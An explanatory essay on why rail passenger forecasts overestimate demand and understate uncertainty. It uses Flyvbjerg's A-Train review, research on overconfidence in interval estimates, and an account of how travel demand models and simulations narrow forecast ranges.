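The passenger numbers depend on what the sponsors meant by "14.1 million". Flyvbjerg treats it as the first-year forecast, but the sponsors also expected first-year demand to be only 60 percent of the forecast because of ramp-up. If 14.1 million was the level before any allowance for ramp-up, the sponsors expected about 8.5 million passengers in the first year, and a ratio of 0.59 would give 5.0 million. The paper doesn't resolve this. The percentages are the same either way, provided that the benchmark forecasts were also for the first year.

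### The rest of the review and the investor's decision

The forecaster listed more than 20 similar forecasts as credentials. When the investor asked how accurate they had been, the forecaster replied that nobody had collected the data or that the data were confidential. It also failed to provide the data it said supported its ramp-up assumptions.

Flyvbjerg's database contained two of the projects on the list. First-year demand was 83 percent below forecast on one and 64 percent below on the other. Four or five years after opening, the shortfalls were still 71 and 60 percent. The second project went bankrupt, and a national audit office wrote that investors had received "grossly overestimated" forecasts.

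The average shortfall was 73 percent for the forecaster's two projects and 41 percent for the benchmark. Flyvbjerg calculates that the forecaster's average overestimate was 4.9 times the benchmark's, which exaggerates the difference because the two figures were calculated differently. The forecaster's 338 percent is the average of two separate overestimates, while the benchmark's 69 percent is converted from its average shortfall. Two railways picked at random from the benchmark would both have shortfalls of 64 percent or more about 7 percent of the time. The forecaster's two results are a good reason for suspicion, but they can't show how accurate its other forecasts were.

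The review also found risks specific to the A-Train. Some of the forecast demand depended on denser building around the stations, but development in the area was dispersed. Fares to the airport seemed high compared with those on other airport lines, and the forecaster had not assessed whether they would put passengers off. The airport was close to the city centre, and earlier research had linked such locations to disappointing rail use.

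The sponsors expected the airport link to carry 10 to 14 percent of the A-Train's passengers but earn 35 to 42 percent of its revenue. If the link attracted half its forecast demand and the rest of the line met its forecast, passenger numbers would be 5 to 7 percent below forecast and revenue 18 to 21 percent below. The sponsors' downside case reduced both by 15 percent, so it did not cover a revenue shortfall this large.

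The forecaster objected that forecasts for privately funded projects had become more accurate and that the A-Train was unique, but offered no evidence for either claim. Flyvbjerg concluded that the forecast was probably too high, and by more than the benchmark's average. The review advised investors not to take on demand risk until someone had reassessed demand and revenue.

The investor decided not to invest. Flyvbjerg doesn't report whether anyone built the A-Train or how many passengers it carried, so the case shows how past errors can inform a decision, but not whether the benchmark predicted this railway's demand well.

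### Comparing the risks at a threshold

An investor can repeat the review's central comparison for any forecast that includes an interval or a downside case with a probability:

1. Fix a threshold before looking at past outcomes. The sponsors' downside case is a convenient choice because they have already attached a probability to it. A lender may prefer the shortfall at which the project could no longer repay its debts.
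2. Read the forecast's probability of a shortfall at least that large, or calculate it from the interval.
3. Count the projects in the reference class that had a shortfall at least that large, and divide by the total number of projects.
4. Report both probabilities, along with their ratio.

The A-Train's sponsors put the probability of a shortfall of 15 percent or more at 5 percent. About 49 of the 61 railways, or 80 percent, had a shortfall that large. The ratio of the historical rate to the sponsors' probability is 80 ÷ 5, or 16.

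The two probabilities must refer to the same quantity. The benchmark covers first-year demand, but a lender with a long loan also depends on demand in later years. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, points out that the first-year error may differ from the error over a project's whole life. The two errors are equal if, for example, demand stays at its first-year level, but the sponsors expected the A-Train's demand to grow.

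The ratio depends heavily on the shortfall threshold. In the next table, the sponsors' probabilities for shortfalls of 22 and 49 percent come from a normal curve with the sponsors' standard deviation. The benchmark figures come from the number of forecasts that were too high, the reported frequency and the quartiles.

| Shortfall | Sponsors' forecast | Benchmark | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
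| Any | 50% | 87% | 1.7 | 37 points |
| 15% or more | 5% | 80% | 16 | 75 points |
| 22% or more | 0.8% | 75% | 95 | 74 points |
| 49% or more | 0.000004% | 50% | 13 million | 50 points |

The ratio becomes extremely large as the forecast's probability of a shortfall approaches zero. The figure of 13 million is of little use for judging the A-Train, because its sponsors never estimated the risk of a 49 percent shortfall. The figure comes from extending a normal curve more than five standard deviations from its centre. A curve with a heavier tail could match the same downside case but put this risk at 0.1 percent, which would make the ratio 500.

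The ratio also has a maximum, because no frequency can exceed 100 percent. It can't be higher than 2 if the forecast's probability is 50 percent, or higher than 20 if the probability is 5 percent. Ratios of 1.7 at the first threshold and 16 at the second are therefore close to their maximums.

Medical researchers have guidelines for a similar problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects when an outcome either happens or doesn't. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a related guideline, states that giving only relative effects can overstate the effect when the outcome is rare. For the A-Train, "80 percent instead of 5 percent" is more informative than "16 times the risk", which could also mean 1.6 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

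Another way to avoid a ratio that grows without bound is to fix the probability and compare the shortfalls. The sponsors' forecast implies a 5 percent chance of a shortfall of at least 15 percent (12.0 million passengers or fewer), while the benchmark implies a 5 percent chance of a shortfall of at least 85 percent (2.1 million or fewer). A lender can use these numbers directly to check whether the project could survive its downside case.

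### How much of the difference is bias?

Flyvbjerg uses the factor of 16 to illustrate how much the sponsors underestimated the variance of demand. But the benchmark differs from their forecast in its centre as well as its spread. Flyvbjerg explains in *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013) that the outside view corrects both.

Flyvbjerg does not calculate how much each correction contributes to the factor of 16. A rough answer comes from treating both the sponsors' forecast and the benchmark as normal curves. If m is the mean ratio, σ the standard deviation and s the shortfall, then:

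P(shortfall of at least s) = Φ((1 − s − m)/σ)

The sponsors' forecast has mean m = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.091. Raising σ to 0.33 only widens the forecast, and lowering m to 0.59 only shifts it down. With both changes, the chance of a shortfall of at least 15 percent is Φ((1 − 0.15 − 0.59)/0.33) = Φ(0.79), or 78 percent, close to the 80 percent in the data.

| Shortfall | First-year passengers | Sponsors' forecast | Wider only | Lower centre only | Both |
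|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% or more | 12.0 million or fewer | 5% | 32% | 99.8% | 78% |
| 50% or more | 7.1 million or fewer | 1 in 50 million | 6.5% | 16% | 39% |
| 75% or more | 3.5 million or fewer | Practically zero | 1.2% | 0.01% | 15% |

Bias is the main reason for the factor of 16. Widening the interval alone raises the risk of a 15 percent shortfall about sixfold, while lowering the centre alone to 0.59 raises it about twentyfold, to 99.8 percent. Widening the interval after lowering the centre reduces the risk to 78 percent, because more outcomes land above 0.85. The factor of 16 is therefore poor evidence of how much the sponsors underestimated the spread. The standard deviations, 33 percent in the benchmark and 9.1 percent in the forecast, are better evidence.

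Spread matters much more for the deepest shortfalls. If a lender cut the forecast to 8.3 million passengers but kept the sponsors' standard deviation, the estimated chance of 3.5 million passengers or fewer would be about 1 in 10,000, compared with 15 percent using the benchmark's mean and standard deviation. If the lender instead widened the standard deviation but left the forecast's bias uncorrected, the estimate would be only 1.2 percent, less than a tenth of the benchmark's figure.

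The result for a 50 percent shortfall is less certain because it depends on how the standard deviation is scaled. The calculation above keeps σ fixed as a share of the original 14.1 million. If errors are proportional to demand, σ should change with the centre. The benchmark's σ of 0.33 is 56 percent of its mean of 0.59, so widening a forecast centred on 1 would require a σ of 0.56. Lowering the centre to 0.59 would shrink the sponsors' σ to about 0.054. The chance of a 50 percent shortfall would then be 19 percent with widening alone and 5 percent with a lower centre alone, which reverses their order. The order stays the same for shortfalls of 15 and 75 percent.

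### Where the normal curve goes wrong

A normal curve with the benchmark's mean and standard deviation puts almost 4 percent of railways below zero passengers. The next table compares the curve's percentiles with those Flyvbjerg reports.

| Percentile of the actual-to-forecast ratio | 61 railways | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10th | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 25th | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 50th | 0.51 | 0.59 |
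| 75th | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 90th | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 95th | 1.10 | 1.13 |

The curve fits well from the upper quartile upwards but poorly at the median and in the lower tail. It overstates how bad the worst outcomes are. At the 5th percentile, it implies 0.7 million passengers for the A-Train instead of 2.1 million, and it puts the chance of a 75 percent shortfall at 15 percent, compared with 12 or 13 percent estimated from the percentiles. But it understates the chance of a 50 percent shortfall, which it puts at 39 percent, although nearly half the railways had one.

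The ratios are skewed, with a median below the mean, because most railways fell well short of their forecasts and a few did much better. Flyvbjerg and Bester found the same kind of skew in 786 public projects of eight types, including dams, roads and railways. Their ratios had a skewness of 1.1, compared with zero for a symmetric distribution. They also had heavier tails than a normal curve, with a kurtosis of 6.5 instead of 3. A normal curve is useful for separating bias from spread, but an investor who has the actual ratios should estimate the risk of a given shortfall by counting how many projects fell at least that far short.

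The outlier is another reason to count past shortfalls rather than rely on a normal curve. With it included, the mean is 0.63 and the standard deviation 0.41, and the risk of a 15 percent shortfall estimated from a normal curve drops from 78 percent to 70. The counted share hardly changes, from 49 out of 61 (80 percent) to 49 out of 62 (79 percent).

### What 61 railways can establish

The 80 percent is an estimate from a limited sample, and another 61 railways would probably give a somewhat different figure. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes the Wilson method for calculating this uncertainty. If p is the observed share, n the number of projects and z the multiple for the chosen level of confidence, the limits are:

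(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.80, n = 61 and z = 1.96, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 88 percent, which is about 14 to 18 times the sponsors' 5 percent. If the sponsors' figure were correct for railways of this kind, about three of the 61 would have had a shortfall of 15 percent or more, instead of 49. Chance cannot credibly explain a difference that large.

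The estimate of the worst outcomes is much less certain. Only about three of the 61 railways lie at or below the 5th percentile, so replacing one or two projects in the sample could change the 85 percent shortfall considerably. Clay Ford of the University of Virginia Library explains how to find a confidence interval for a percentile without assuming that the outcomes follow a particular curve. The method ranks the outcomes and uses the binomial distribution to find the probability that the true percentile lies between two of them.

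With 61 projects, a 95 percent confidence interval for the 5th percentile runs from the lowest ratio to the ninth lowest. Flyvbjerg doesn't publish the ninth-lowest ratio, but it should lie between the 10th percentile, 0.23, and the lower quartile, 0.35. The true shortfall at the 5 percent level could therefore plausibly be as small as 65 to 77 percent, which is still more than four times the 15 percent in the sponsors' downside case. There is also a 4 percent chance that a random sample of 61 contains no project from the worst 5 percent, in which case even the lowest ratio would understate the shortfall.

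These calculations assume that the railways are a random sample with unrelated errors. Shared shocks such as recessions make the true uncertainty larger. Data collection can also introduce bias, which confidence intervals don't measure. Flyvbjerg notes that railway managers who answer questionnaires can often choose from several forecasts and passenger counts, and may pick the pair that makes their project look best. One experienced researcher warned that a national railway would be unable to resist doing this. If managers do choose this way, the real frequency of large shortfalls is higher than 80 percent.

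Välilä notes that the database is not freely accessible, so other researchers can't easily check the figures. An investor with a different break-even point, such as a 30 percent shortfall, can infer from the published quartiles that between half and three-quarters of the railways fell at least that far short. Finding the exact number would require the individual ratios.

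## Why do people set forecast intervals too narrow?

The A-Train's forecast interval was far narrower than the record of earlier railways justified. Sponsors have a motive to play down risk, but people also give intervals that are too narrow when they have no such motive. Psychologists call this overprecision, which is separate from optimism about the outcome.

### Kahneman and Tversky's explanation

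Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish singular from distributional information in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department that they published in 1979. Singular information, which the inside view relies on, describes the case at hand, such as a railway's route and fares. Distributional information, which the outside view relies on, describes how similar cases turned out, such as the actual-to-forecast ratios of earlier railways.

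Kahneman and Tversky argue that people rely mainly on information about the case at hand, even when it is sparse and unreliable. Scientists and writers, for example, keep underestimating how long a project will take despite having missed earlier deadlines. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalised for it. Knowing a case in detail can also make it seem unique, so past cases look irrelevant.

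The wording of a question affects which information people use. If an analyst asks what a new product will cost to develop, experts tend to add up the costs of its components. If the analyst asks by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget, they are more likely to think of past overruns. For a railway, the equivalent question would be what share of the forecast passengers will appear, instead of how many passengers there will be.

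The same neglect of past outcomes makes people set intervals too narrow. In experiments that Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave a range that they were 98 percent sure contained the true answer. The answer typically fell outside the range more than 25 percent of the time, instead of the expected 2 percent. If errors follow a normal curve centred on the best guess, an interval that misses 25 percent of outcomes is about half as wide as one that misses 2 percent.

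Kahneman and Tversky propose four causes, without estimating how much each contributes. One is that people are almost as confident when their evidence is poor as when it is good. In experiments, the size of a sample had little effect on how much people trusted it. If a forecaster asks drivers whether they would switch to a new railway, the sampling error is about three times as large with 200 drivers as with 2,000, so the smaller survey calls for a wider interval. People make some allowance for ignorance, but too little. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents knew less about the distance from New Delhi to Peking than about the nearly equal distance from London to Tel Aviv, and they gave wider intervals for it. The true distance still fell outside their intervals 28 percent of the time for New Delhi to Peking, compared with 15 percent for London to Tel Aviv.

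People also trust consistent evidence too much. When Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to predict students' class standing, a single B led to about the same prediction as an A and a C together. But participants were much more confident with the single B, although two grades contain more information than one. A demand forecaster might likewise become more confident when two models both predict about 10 million passengers. If both models use the same population projection and survey, they will agree even when those inputs are wrong.

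Experts often assume normal conditions without saying so. A railway forecaster, for example, may leave out a recession, a competing bus service or a delay in building homes near the stations. Suppose an interval has a 90 percent chance of containing actual demand if five assumptions hold, and each assumption has an independent 90 percent chance of holding. All five will hold only 59 percent of the time. If demand falls outside the interval whenever any assumption fails, the interval will contain actual demand only 53 percent of the time. Most such failures would reduce demand, so ignoring them also makes the forecast too high on average.

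The last cause is anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later judgements. Forecasters usually choose a best guess before they consider extreme outcomes. A forecaster who starts at 10 million passengers and works downwards might stop at 8.5 million, where the number begins to look implausible. Starting from the worst results on comparable lines and working upwards might produce a much lower limit.

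Urging people to spread out their extreme values does little to solve the problem, as the decision researchers Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found in an early experiment. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the necessary correction is too large to feel right. To accept the wider interval, a person has to change their basic view of the problem and treat an event that seemed very unlikely, with a 2 percent chance, as fairly probable, with a 30 percent chance. Kahneman and Tversky suggest calculating the width from past cases instead.

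### Why weather forecasters did better

Weather forecasters were an exception. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the share of next-day temperatures that fell outside their intervals closely matched the stated probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition and feedback. Forecasters see similar weather patterns many times and learn the outcome a day later, so they can judge from experience how often each outcome follows a given pattern.

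Project forecasters rarely have this opportunity. A railway may take many years to plan and build, and the forecaster may have changed jobs by the time it opens. Each project also differs from the last, which makes it harder to tell a bad forecast from bad luck. The A-Train's forecaster, for example, could not or would not say how accurate its earlier forecasts had been.

Feedback may be necessary for good intervals, but other evidence suggests it isn't sufficient. The psychologists Albert Mannes and Don Moore had people guess local temperatures and told them how accurate they had been. In some rounds, participants earned lottery tickets for guesses that were correct or too high, so anyone unsure had a reason to guess high. They raised their guesses, but by less than their actual accuracy called for. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in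 Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, only feedback that exaggerated the errors by a factor of 2.5 counteracted this overprecision.

Economic forecasters get regular feedback too. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey. The forecasters were 53 percent confident on average but right only 23 percent of the time. A summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), adds that the forecasts showed little optimistic bias. These economists were therefore overconfident without being overly optimistic, whereas rail forecasters are usually both.

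The time horizon also matters. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), an analysis by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared squared errors in the same survey with the variance implied by the forecasts. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the implied variance, so the standard deviations should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, forecasters were slightly too cautious. The estimates of overconfidence at the longer horizons are imprecise, and those for inflation are compatible with none. Still, forecasts for new railways usually extend much further than two years ahead, where forecasters have even less experience to learn from.

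*Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) attributes errors in this survey to forecasters' excessive trust in their private information. This resembles the preference for singular information that Kahneman and Tversky described.

### Do experts give better intervals?

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested whether experts' intervals are more reliable than novices', using 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90 percent intervals for 20 questions about the IT industry and 20 about the university. Each group was expert on one set and novice on the other, which separated the effect of knowledge from differences in age or education. Participants were told to expect about four of their 40 intervals to miss the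 correct answer.

On questions that asked for a percentage, experts' intervals contained the true value 44 percent of the time and novices' intervals 41 percent. The experts' best guesses, measured by the midpoints of their intervals, were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, which cancelled almost all of the benefit. On questions that asked for a quantity, experts' intervals contained the true value somewhat more often than novices' did, 43 percent of the time compared with 36 percent, because their midpoints were closer to the truth and their intervals were no narrower.

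Experts may give narrow intervals partly because clients value them. A buyer learns more from a house valuation of $480,000 to $520,000 than from one of $200,000 to $800,000, and may prefer the narrower range even if the house sells for $525,000. The danger is that clients also expect narrow intervals to be reliable. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts' intervals to contain the right answer 75 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 44 percent. An investor who makes the same mistake would trust the width of an interval because the consultant is experienced, although experience is mainly a reason to trust the centre. The record of rail forecasts gives reason to doubt the centre as well.

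### Asking for the interval in another way

The width of an interval depends on how the question is asked. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking for an 80 percent interval. One was to ask for a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The other was to ask for a number with a 90 percent chance of being too low, and then for one with a 90 percent chance of being too high. The two methods should give the same interval, but separate questions produced somewhat wider ones, possibly because people search their memory twice and find more varied evidence. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite an experiment in which 80 percent intervals contained the answer 39 percent of the time when people gave a range, and 57 percent when they gave the limits separately.

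Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, went further and made people consider every possible outcome. Their method divides the whole range into bins, such as temperatures of 50 to 59 and 60 to 69 degrees. Participants give each bin a probability, and these must add up to 100 percent. The researchers then calculate a 90 percent interval by starting with the most likely bin and adding neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90 percent.

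| Participants | Question | Hit rate, ordinary 90% interval | Hit rate, 90% interval from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month's time | 74% | 88% |
| 116 | Temperature in Washington, DC, in a month's time | 29% | 74% |
| 334 | Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The bins did not improve people's best guesses, but in the third experiment they doubled the average width of the intervals, from 18 to 36 years. The number of participants makes the temperature results look more solid than they are, because everyone in an experiment was predicting the weather on nearly the same days. A cold spell could make many intervals miss at once, which may be why ordinary intervals did so much worse in Washington than in Pittsburgh. The first experiment also tested asking for the two limits separately, which gave a hit rate of 74 percent, no better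 than asking for an ordinary range.

Haran and colleagues concluded that bins change how people think, partly because participants who had used them gave wider ordinary intervals afterwards. Hu and Simmons (2023) disagree in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* They suspect that people who see a row of bins feel obliged to put some probability in most of them, including those they consider impossible. The interval would then widen without any change in belief.

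Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered studies to test whether bins reduce confidence. Participants first made a best guess, for example about how many points an American football team would score. Some then filled in bins. All of them rated their confidence in the guess in the same way, and in one study they could bet on it. Filling in the bins sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. They also failed to replicate the effect on later intervals.

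The two sets of results are compatible, because one concerns the width of intervals and the other concerns confidence in a best guess. Bins could still help a lender who needs a realistic range, even if they leave the forecaster as confident as before. But the lender would have to choose the bins carefully, because in the Washington experiment, dividing the same range into more bins produced narrower intervals. Since the layout of the bins can change the width of an interval, they are a poor substitute for data on past errors.

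### How much of the overconfidence is an artefact?

Some of the evidence for overconfidence comes from tasks in which people choose between two answers and state how sure they are. Critics have shown that these tasks can exaggerate overconfidence, because researchers may pick too many questions where a normally reliable clue points to the wrong answer. For example, someone who assumes that a country's most famous city is its capital will usually be right, but will look overconfident on a quiz full of exceptions.

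Random error can also make people look overconfident. Suppose people's stated confidence varies by chance around a well-founded level. If a researcher looks only at answers given with 95 percent confidence, the stated confidence will be too high by chance for many of them. Fewer than 95 percent of those answers will then be correct, even if people are not overconfident on average.

These objections also apply to intervals, but they explain less. If a person's intervals vary randomly in width, the narrow ones lose more coverage than the wide ones gain. Suppose half of someone's 90 percent intervals are half as wide as they should be, and the other half are 1.5 times as wide. If errors are normally distributed, the narrow intervals would contain the true value 59 percent of the time and the wide ones 99 percent, or 79 percent overall. Even this much variation would not produce the hit rates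 of about 40 percent that McKenzie and colleagues observed. Soll and Klayman found that random variation contributed to the misses, but that intervals were also systematically too narrow.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, chose their questions at random to reduce the problem of trick questions. They asked 594 people about everyday quantities in large US cities, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker, and had them divide the probability among several ranges of possible answers. The probabilities that participants gave to the ranges they favoured were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

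The experiments also suggest why people's intervals are too narrow. Participants judged fairly well how much commuting times or incomes vary within a city, but they did not widen their answers to allow for being wrong about the typical commute or income. Telling some participants the median made their answers more accurate, but no narrower than those of people who had to guess it. In another experiment, participants gave an average probability of 41 percent to the range they thought most common, but only 28 percent of people were in it.

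A demand forecaster could make the same mistake. They might correctly estimate that ridership on an established railway varies by 5 percent from year to year, then use that figure to set the interval for a new one. The interval would leave out the much larger uncertainty about whether the new railway will settle at 10 million passengers or 6 million.

### From quiz questions to demand forecasts

Researchers can use general-knowledge questions to collect thousands of intervals and check them immediately. The results show that people tend to set intervals too narrow when they have to turn partial knowledge into a range, even without a financial motive to hide risk. But they can't show how large the problem is for a professional who has months to work, a model, and colleagues to check the result. The experts McKenzie and colleagues studied knew their subject, but they did not normally estimate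 such figures at work.

Studies of professionals doing more familiar tasks give mixed results. In one cited by McKenzie and colleagues, experts and well-informed novices predicted exchange rates a day and a week ahead, and both groups' 90 percent intervals contained the actual rate only 40 to 56 percent of the time. In another, auditors estimated account balances, and their 98 percent intervals contained the correct balance 93 percent of the time. The auditors had received detailed training in probability and a chance to revise their answers, which may explain their success as much as their expertise does. Soll and colleagues cite research in which people were less overconfident when they predicted stock prices from a series of past values than when they answered general-knowledge questions. Demand forecasters who work from traffic counts on an existing road may therefore do better than the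 quiz results suggest.

Forecasts made with a model still depend on judgement. Kahneman and Tversky note that people choose which variables to include, how much weight to give them and what starting values to use. In each choice, people can trust thin evidence too much or assume normal conditions without saying so.

Even with its bias removed, the A-Train's interval would have been about as unreliable as those in the experiments. The sponsors' range was plus or minus 15 percent of the forecast. If they had centred it on the benchmark's average, it would have contained about 35 percent of outcomes, assuming a normal curve. The ordinary 90 percent intervals in Haran and colleagues' experiments contained 29 to 74 percent. This similarity does not prove a common cause, because the A-Train's forecaster took the range from simulations for other projects instead of guessing it directly.

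## Why do forecasting models and project selection hide the spread?

The A-Train's downside case came from computer simulations. The width of a simulated interval depends on which inputs the forecaster varies and by how much, so even an honest and careful forecaster can produce one that is much too narrow. Project selection is another problem, because governments and investors tend to choose projects with high forecasts, some of which are high only by mistake.

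### How a travel demand model produces a number

Forecasts for a new line usually come from a model of all travel in the region. Forecasters divide the region into zones and estimate each zone's population, jobs and incomes in the forecast year. The traditional model then has four steps, which *The Propagation of Uncertainty Through Travel Demand Models* (Zhao and Kockelman, 2000) sets out for part of the Dallas–Fort Worth area.

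The first step estimates how many trips start in each zone. Zhao and Kockelman multiply the number of households by a trip rate. At their average rate of 2.3 commuting trips per household, a zone with 10,000 households produces 23,000 trips. Other models vary the rate with income and car ownership.

The second step divides these trips among destinations. If T(i) trips start in zone i, the number going to zone j is:

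T(i,j) = T(i) × A(j)F(i,j) ÷ the sum of A(k)F(i,k) over all zones k

Here A(j) is the number of trips that zone j attracts, which depends mainly on how many jobs it has. F gets smaller as the journey gets longer or more expensive. Suppose 20 percent of the trips, or 4,600, go to the city centre.

The third step splits the trips between public transport and cars:

P(train) = e^V(train) ÷ (e^V(train) + e^V(car))

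V measures how attractive each option is. It falls as travel time rises, and many models also include fares and fuel costs. The train's V also includes a constant for whatever else makes people prefer or avoid it. If driving takes 30 minutes, a train that takes 40 minutes would attract 30 percent of the trips, or about 1,380, and one that takes 50 minutes would attract 24 percent, or about 1,110. These shares are based on Zhao and Kockelman's average values, assuming that they measured time in minutes.

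The last step assigns trips to routes. Traffic slows a road, which can make another route quicker, so the software repeats the calculation until no traveller could save time by switching routes. With Zhao and Kockelman's values, a road at full capacity takes 84 percent longer to drive than an empty one.

Each step uses the results of the one before, so errors multiply. If the zone had 10 percent fewer households than forecast and the train took 50 minutes instead of 40, ridership from the zone would be 28 percent below forecast.

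### From one run to an interval

The simplest way to explore uncertainty is a sensitivity test, in which the forecaster changes one input and runs the model again. In the slower train example above, the test shows how much a 10-minute delay would matter, but not how likely the delay is or what would happen if other inputs were also wrong.

A forecaster can answer those questions with a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain input and draws new values for every run. After 100 runs or more, the middle 90 percent of the results form a 90 percent interval. An input that keeps the same value in every run adds nothing to the interval's width, however uncertain it is.

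Suppose a forecaster predicts 10 million passengers by multiplying four inputs: the population near the line, the number of trips per person, the share of trips that the line could serve, and the share of those that people would make by train. The errors in their logarithms have standard deviations of 10, 10, 20 and 15 percent. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the variance of the forecast's log error is:

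σ² = sum of all σᵢ² + 2 × sum of ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over all pairs

The second sum covers the correlations, ρ, between inputs. It is zero if the inputs are independent. If the forecaster varies only the first two inputs, σ is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 14 percent. The table assumes normally distributed log errors and a forecast that is as likely to be too high as too low.

| What varies | σ | 90% interval | Shortfall of 30% or more | Shortfall of 50% or more |
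|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two inputs, independent | 14% | 7.9 to 12.6 million | 0.6% | 1 in 2 million |
| All four, independent | 29% | 6.2 to 16.0 million | 11% | 0.8% |
| All four, with correlations of 0.5 | 44% | 4.9 to 20.6 million | 21% | 5.7% |

The simulation with two inputs captures only about a tenth of the variance in the last row. Its output would give no sign of the missing variance, and running it 10,000 times instead of 100 would only estimate the same too-narrow spread more precisely.

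A forecaster who ignores correlations between inputs can understate the uncertainty, because several inputs may fall short together. For example, a weak economy might slow house building near the line and also reduce commuting. Negative correlations narrow the interval, so ignoring all correlations could instead overstate the uncertainty, but this is unlikely if most inputs depend on the same economy.

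### What forecasters usually hold fixed

*Uncertainty in Traffic Forecasts* (de Jong, Pieters and colleagues, 2005) reports that thousands of papers discuss transport forecasts, but few measure how uncertain those forecasts are. Most that do draw each input separately, which ignores the links between inputs.

De Jong and colleagues took more care when they tested the Dutch national transport model. They used data from 1960 to 2000 to estimate how income, car ownership, fuel prices, employment and other inputs had moved together, then drew the inputs jointly. To focus on long-term change, they averaged growth over 20-year periods. Only two such periods fit into 40 years without overlapping, so the estimated correlations are based on little data. In one draw, income doubled between 1995 and 2020 while retail employment fell by 23 percent.

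Even this simulation left out several sources of uncertainty. The researchers treated public transport fares, parking costs and travel speeds as policy choices, so they held them constant. They also cut off extreme draws and limited growth in car ownership to between 1 and 4 percent a year. Half of the draws reached one of those limits, so the simulation probably understated the uncertainty about car ownership.

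Land use was also partly fixed. When national income or employment rose, it rose by the same percentage in every zone. Such a simulation can't represent a future in which the country grows as expected but nobody builds homes beside the new stations, a risk the A-Train faced.

Forecasters may treat planned policies as certain. The KiM Netherlands Institute for Transport Policy Analysis (2010) examined 42 Dutch forecasts from 1970 to 2000 and advised caution about assuming that planned policies will happen. For example, a railway forecast might assume that the city will raise parking charges. If the council later decides against it, fewer drivers will switch to the train than forecast. A simulation that uses the higher charge in every run would not include that outcome.

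A simulation also leaves out the risk from any competitor that isn't in the model. For example, it can vary the fare of a rival bus service only if the model includes that service. The Department for Transport lists modes of transport that don't yet exist as a source of uncertainty. Forecasters can't assign a reliable probability to every possible rival, but leaving them all out amounts to assuming that none will appear.

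Forecasters rarely vary the structure of the model. The mode choice formula above assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of travellers from every existing one. If a new tram took most of its passengers from buses, a forecaster who used the formula would expect too many drivers to switch, and would make the same mistake in all 100 runs. Comparing models with different structures would reveal some of this uncertainty.

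### What the simulations found

Zhao and Kockelman ran their model 100 times, with 25 zones and 818 road links. Every input and coefficient had a standard deviation of 30 percent of its mean, and household and job numbers had correlations of 0.3. Average uncertainty grew through the model's first three steps and fell in the last, though generally not below the original 30 percent. Traffic on the two links they examined closely had standard deviations of 31 and 32 percent. Total distance driven had a lower standard deviation, 24 percent, because errors on different roads partly cancelled out.

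Zhao and Kockelman acknowledge that the 30 percent was an arbitrary choice, so their results show how uncertainty passes through a model, but not how much uncertainty there is. At least three later studies still used the same figure, according to a review in Gibbons and Macfarlane's *Evaluating the Impacts of Parameter Uncertainty in a Practical Transportation Demand Model* (2025).

De Jong and colleagues based their input distributions on historical data instead. They ran the Dutch model 20 times with different inputs, 20 times with different coefficients and 10 times with both, then repeated all 50 runs with a planned extension of the A16 motorway near Rotterdam included. The table gives standard deviations as percentages of the mean forecast for 2020. A tour is a journey out and back.

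| Forecast | Inputs vary | Coefficients vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tours by all modes, national | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Tours by car drivers, national | 11.7% | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Tours by train, national | 15.3% | 2.4% | 16.2% |
| Traffic on the existing A20, towards Rotterdam | 4.8% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Traffic on the new A16 link, towards the A20 | 14.8% | 6.4% | 15.7% |

The total number of tours was much easier to predict than the number by train, because someone who doesn't take the train usually travels another way. The forecast for the new road was about three times as uncertain as the forecast for the existing one. Uncertainty in the inputs mattered far more than uncertainty in the coefficients, but this comparison is limited because every run used the same equations. The researchers did allow for some errors in the model's form when they estimated how uncertain the coefficients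 were.

Other studies disagree about which source of uncertainty matters most. Gibbons and Macfarlane describe a study of a planned high-speed railway in Portugal in which population and income data contributed least to the uncertainty and terms specific to each mode of travel contributed most. Forecasters have little evidence for those terms when nothing like the new line exists nearby. In a model of Singapore, results varied by 3 to 49 percent when the coefficients varied by no more than 19 percent.

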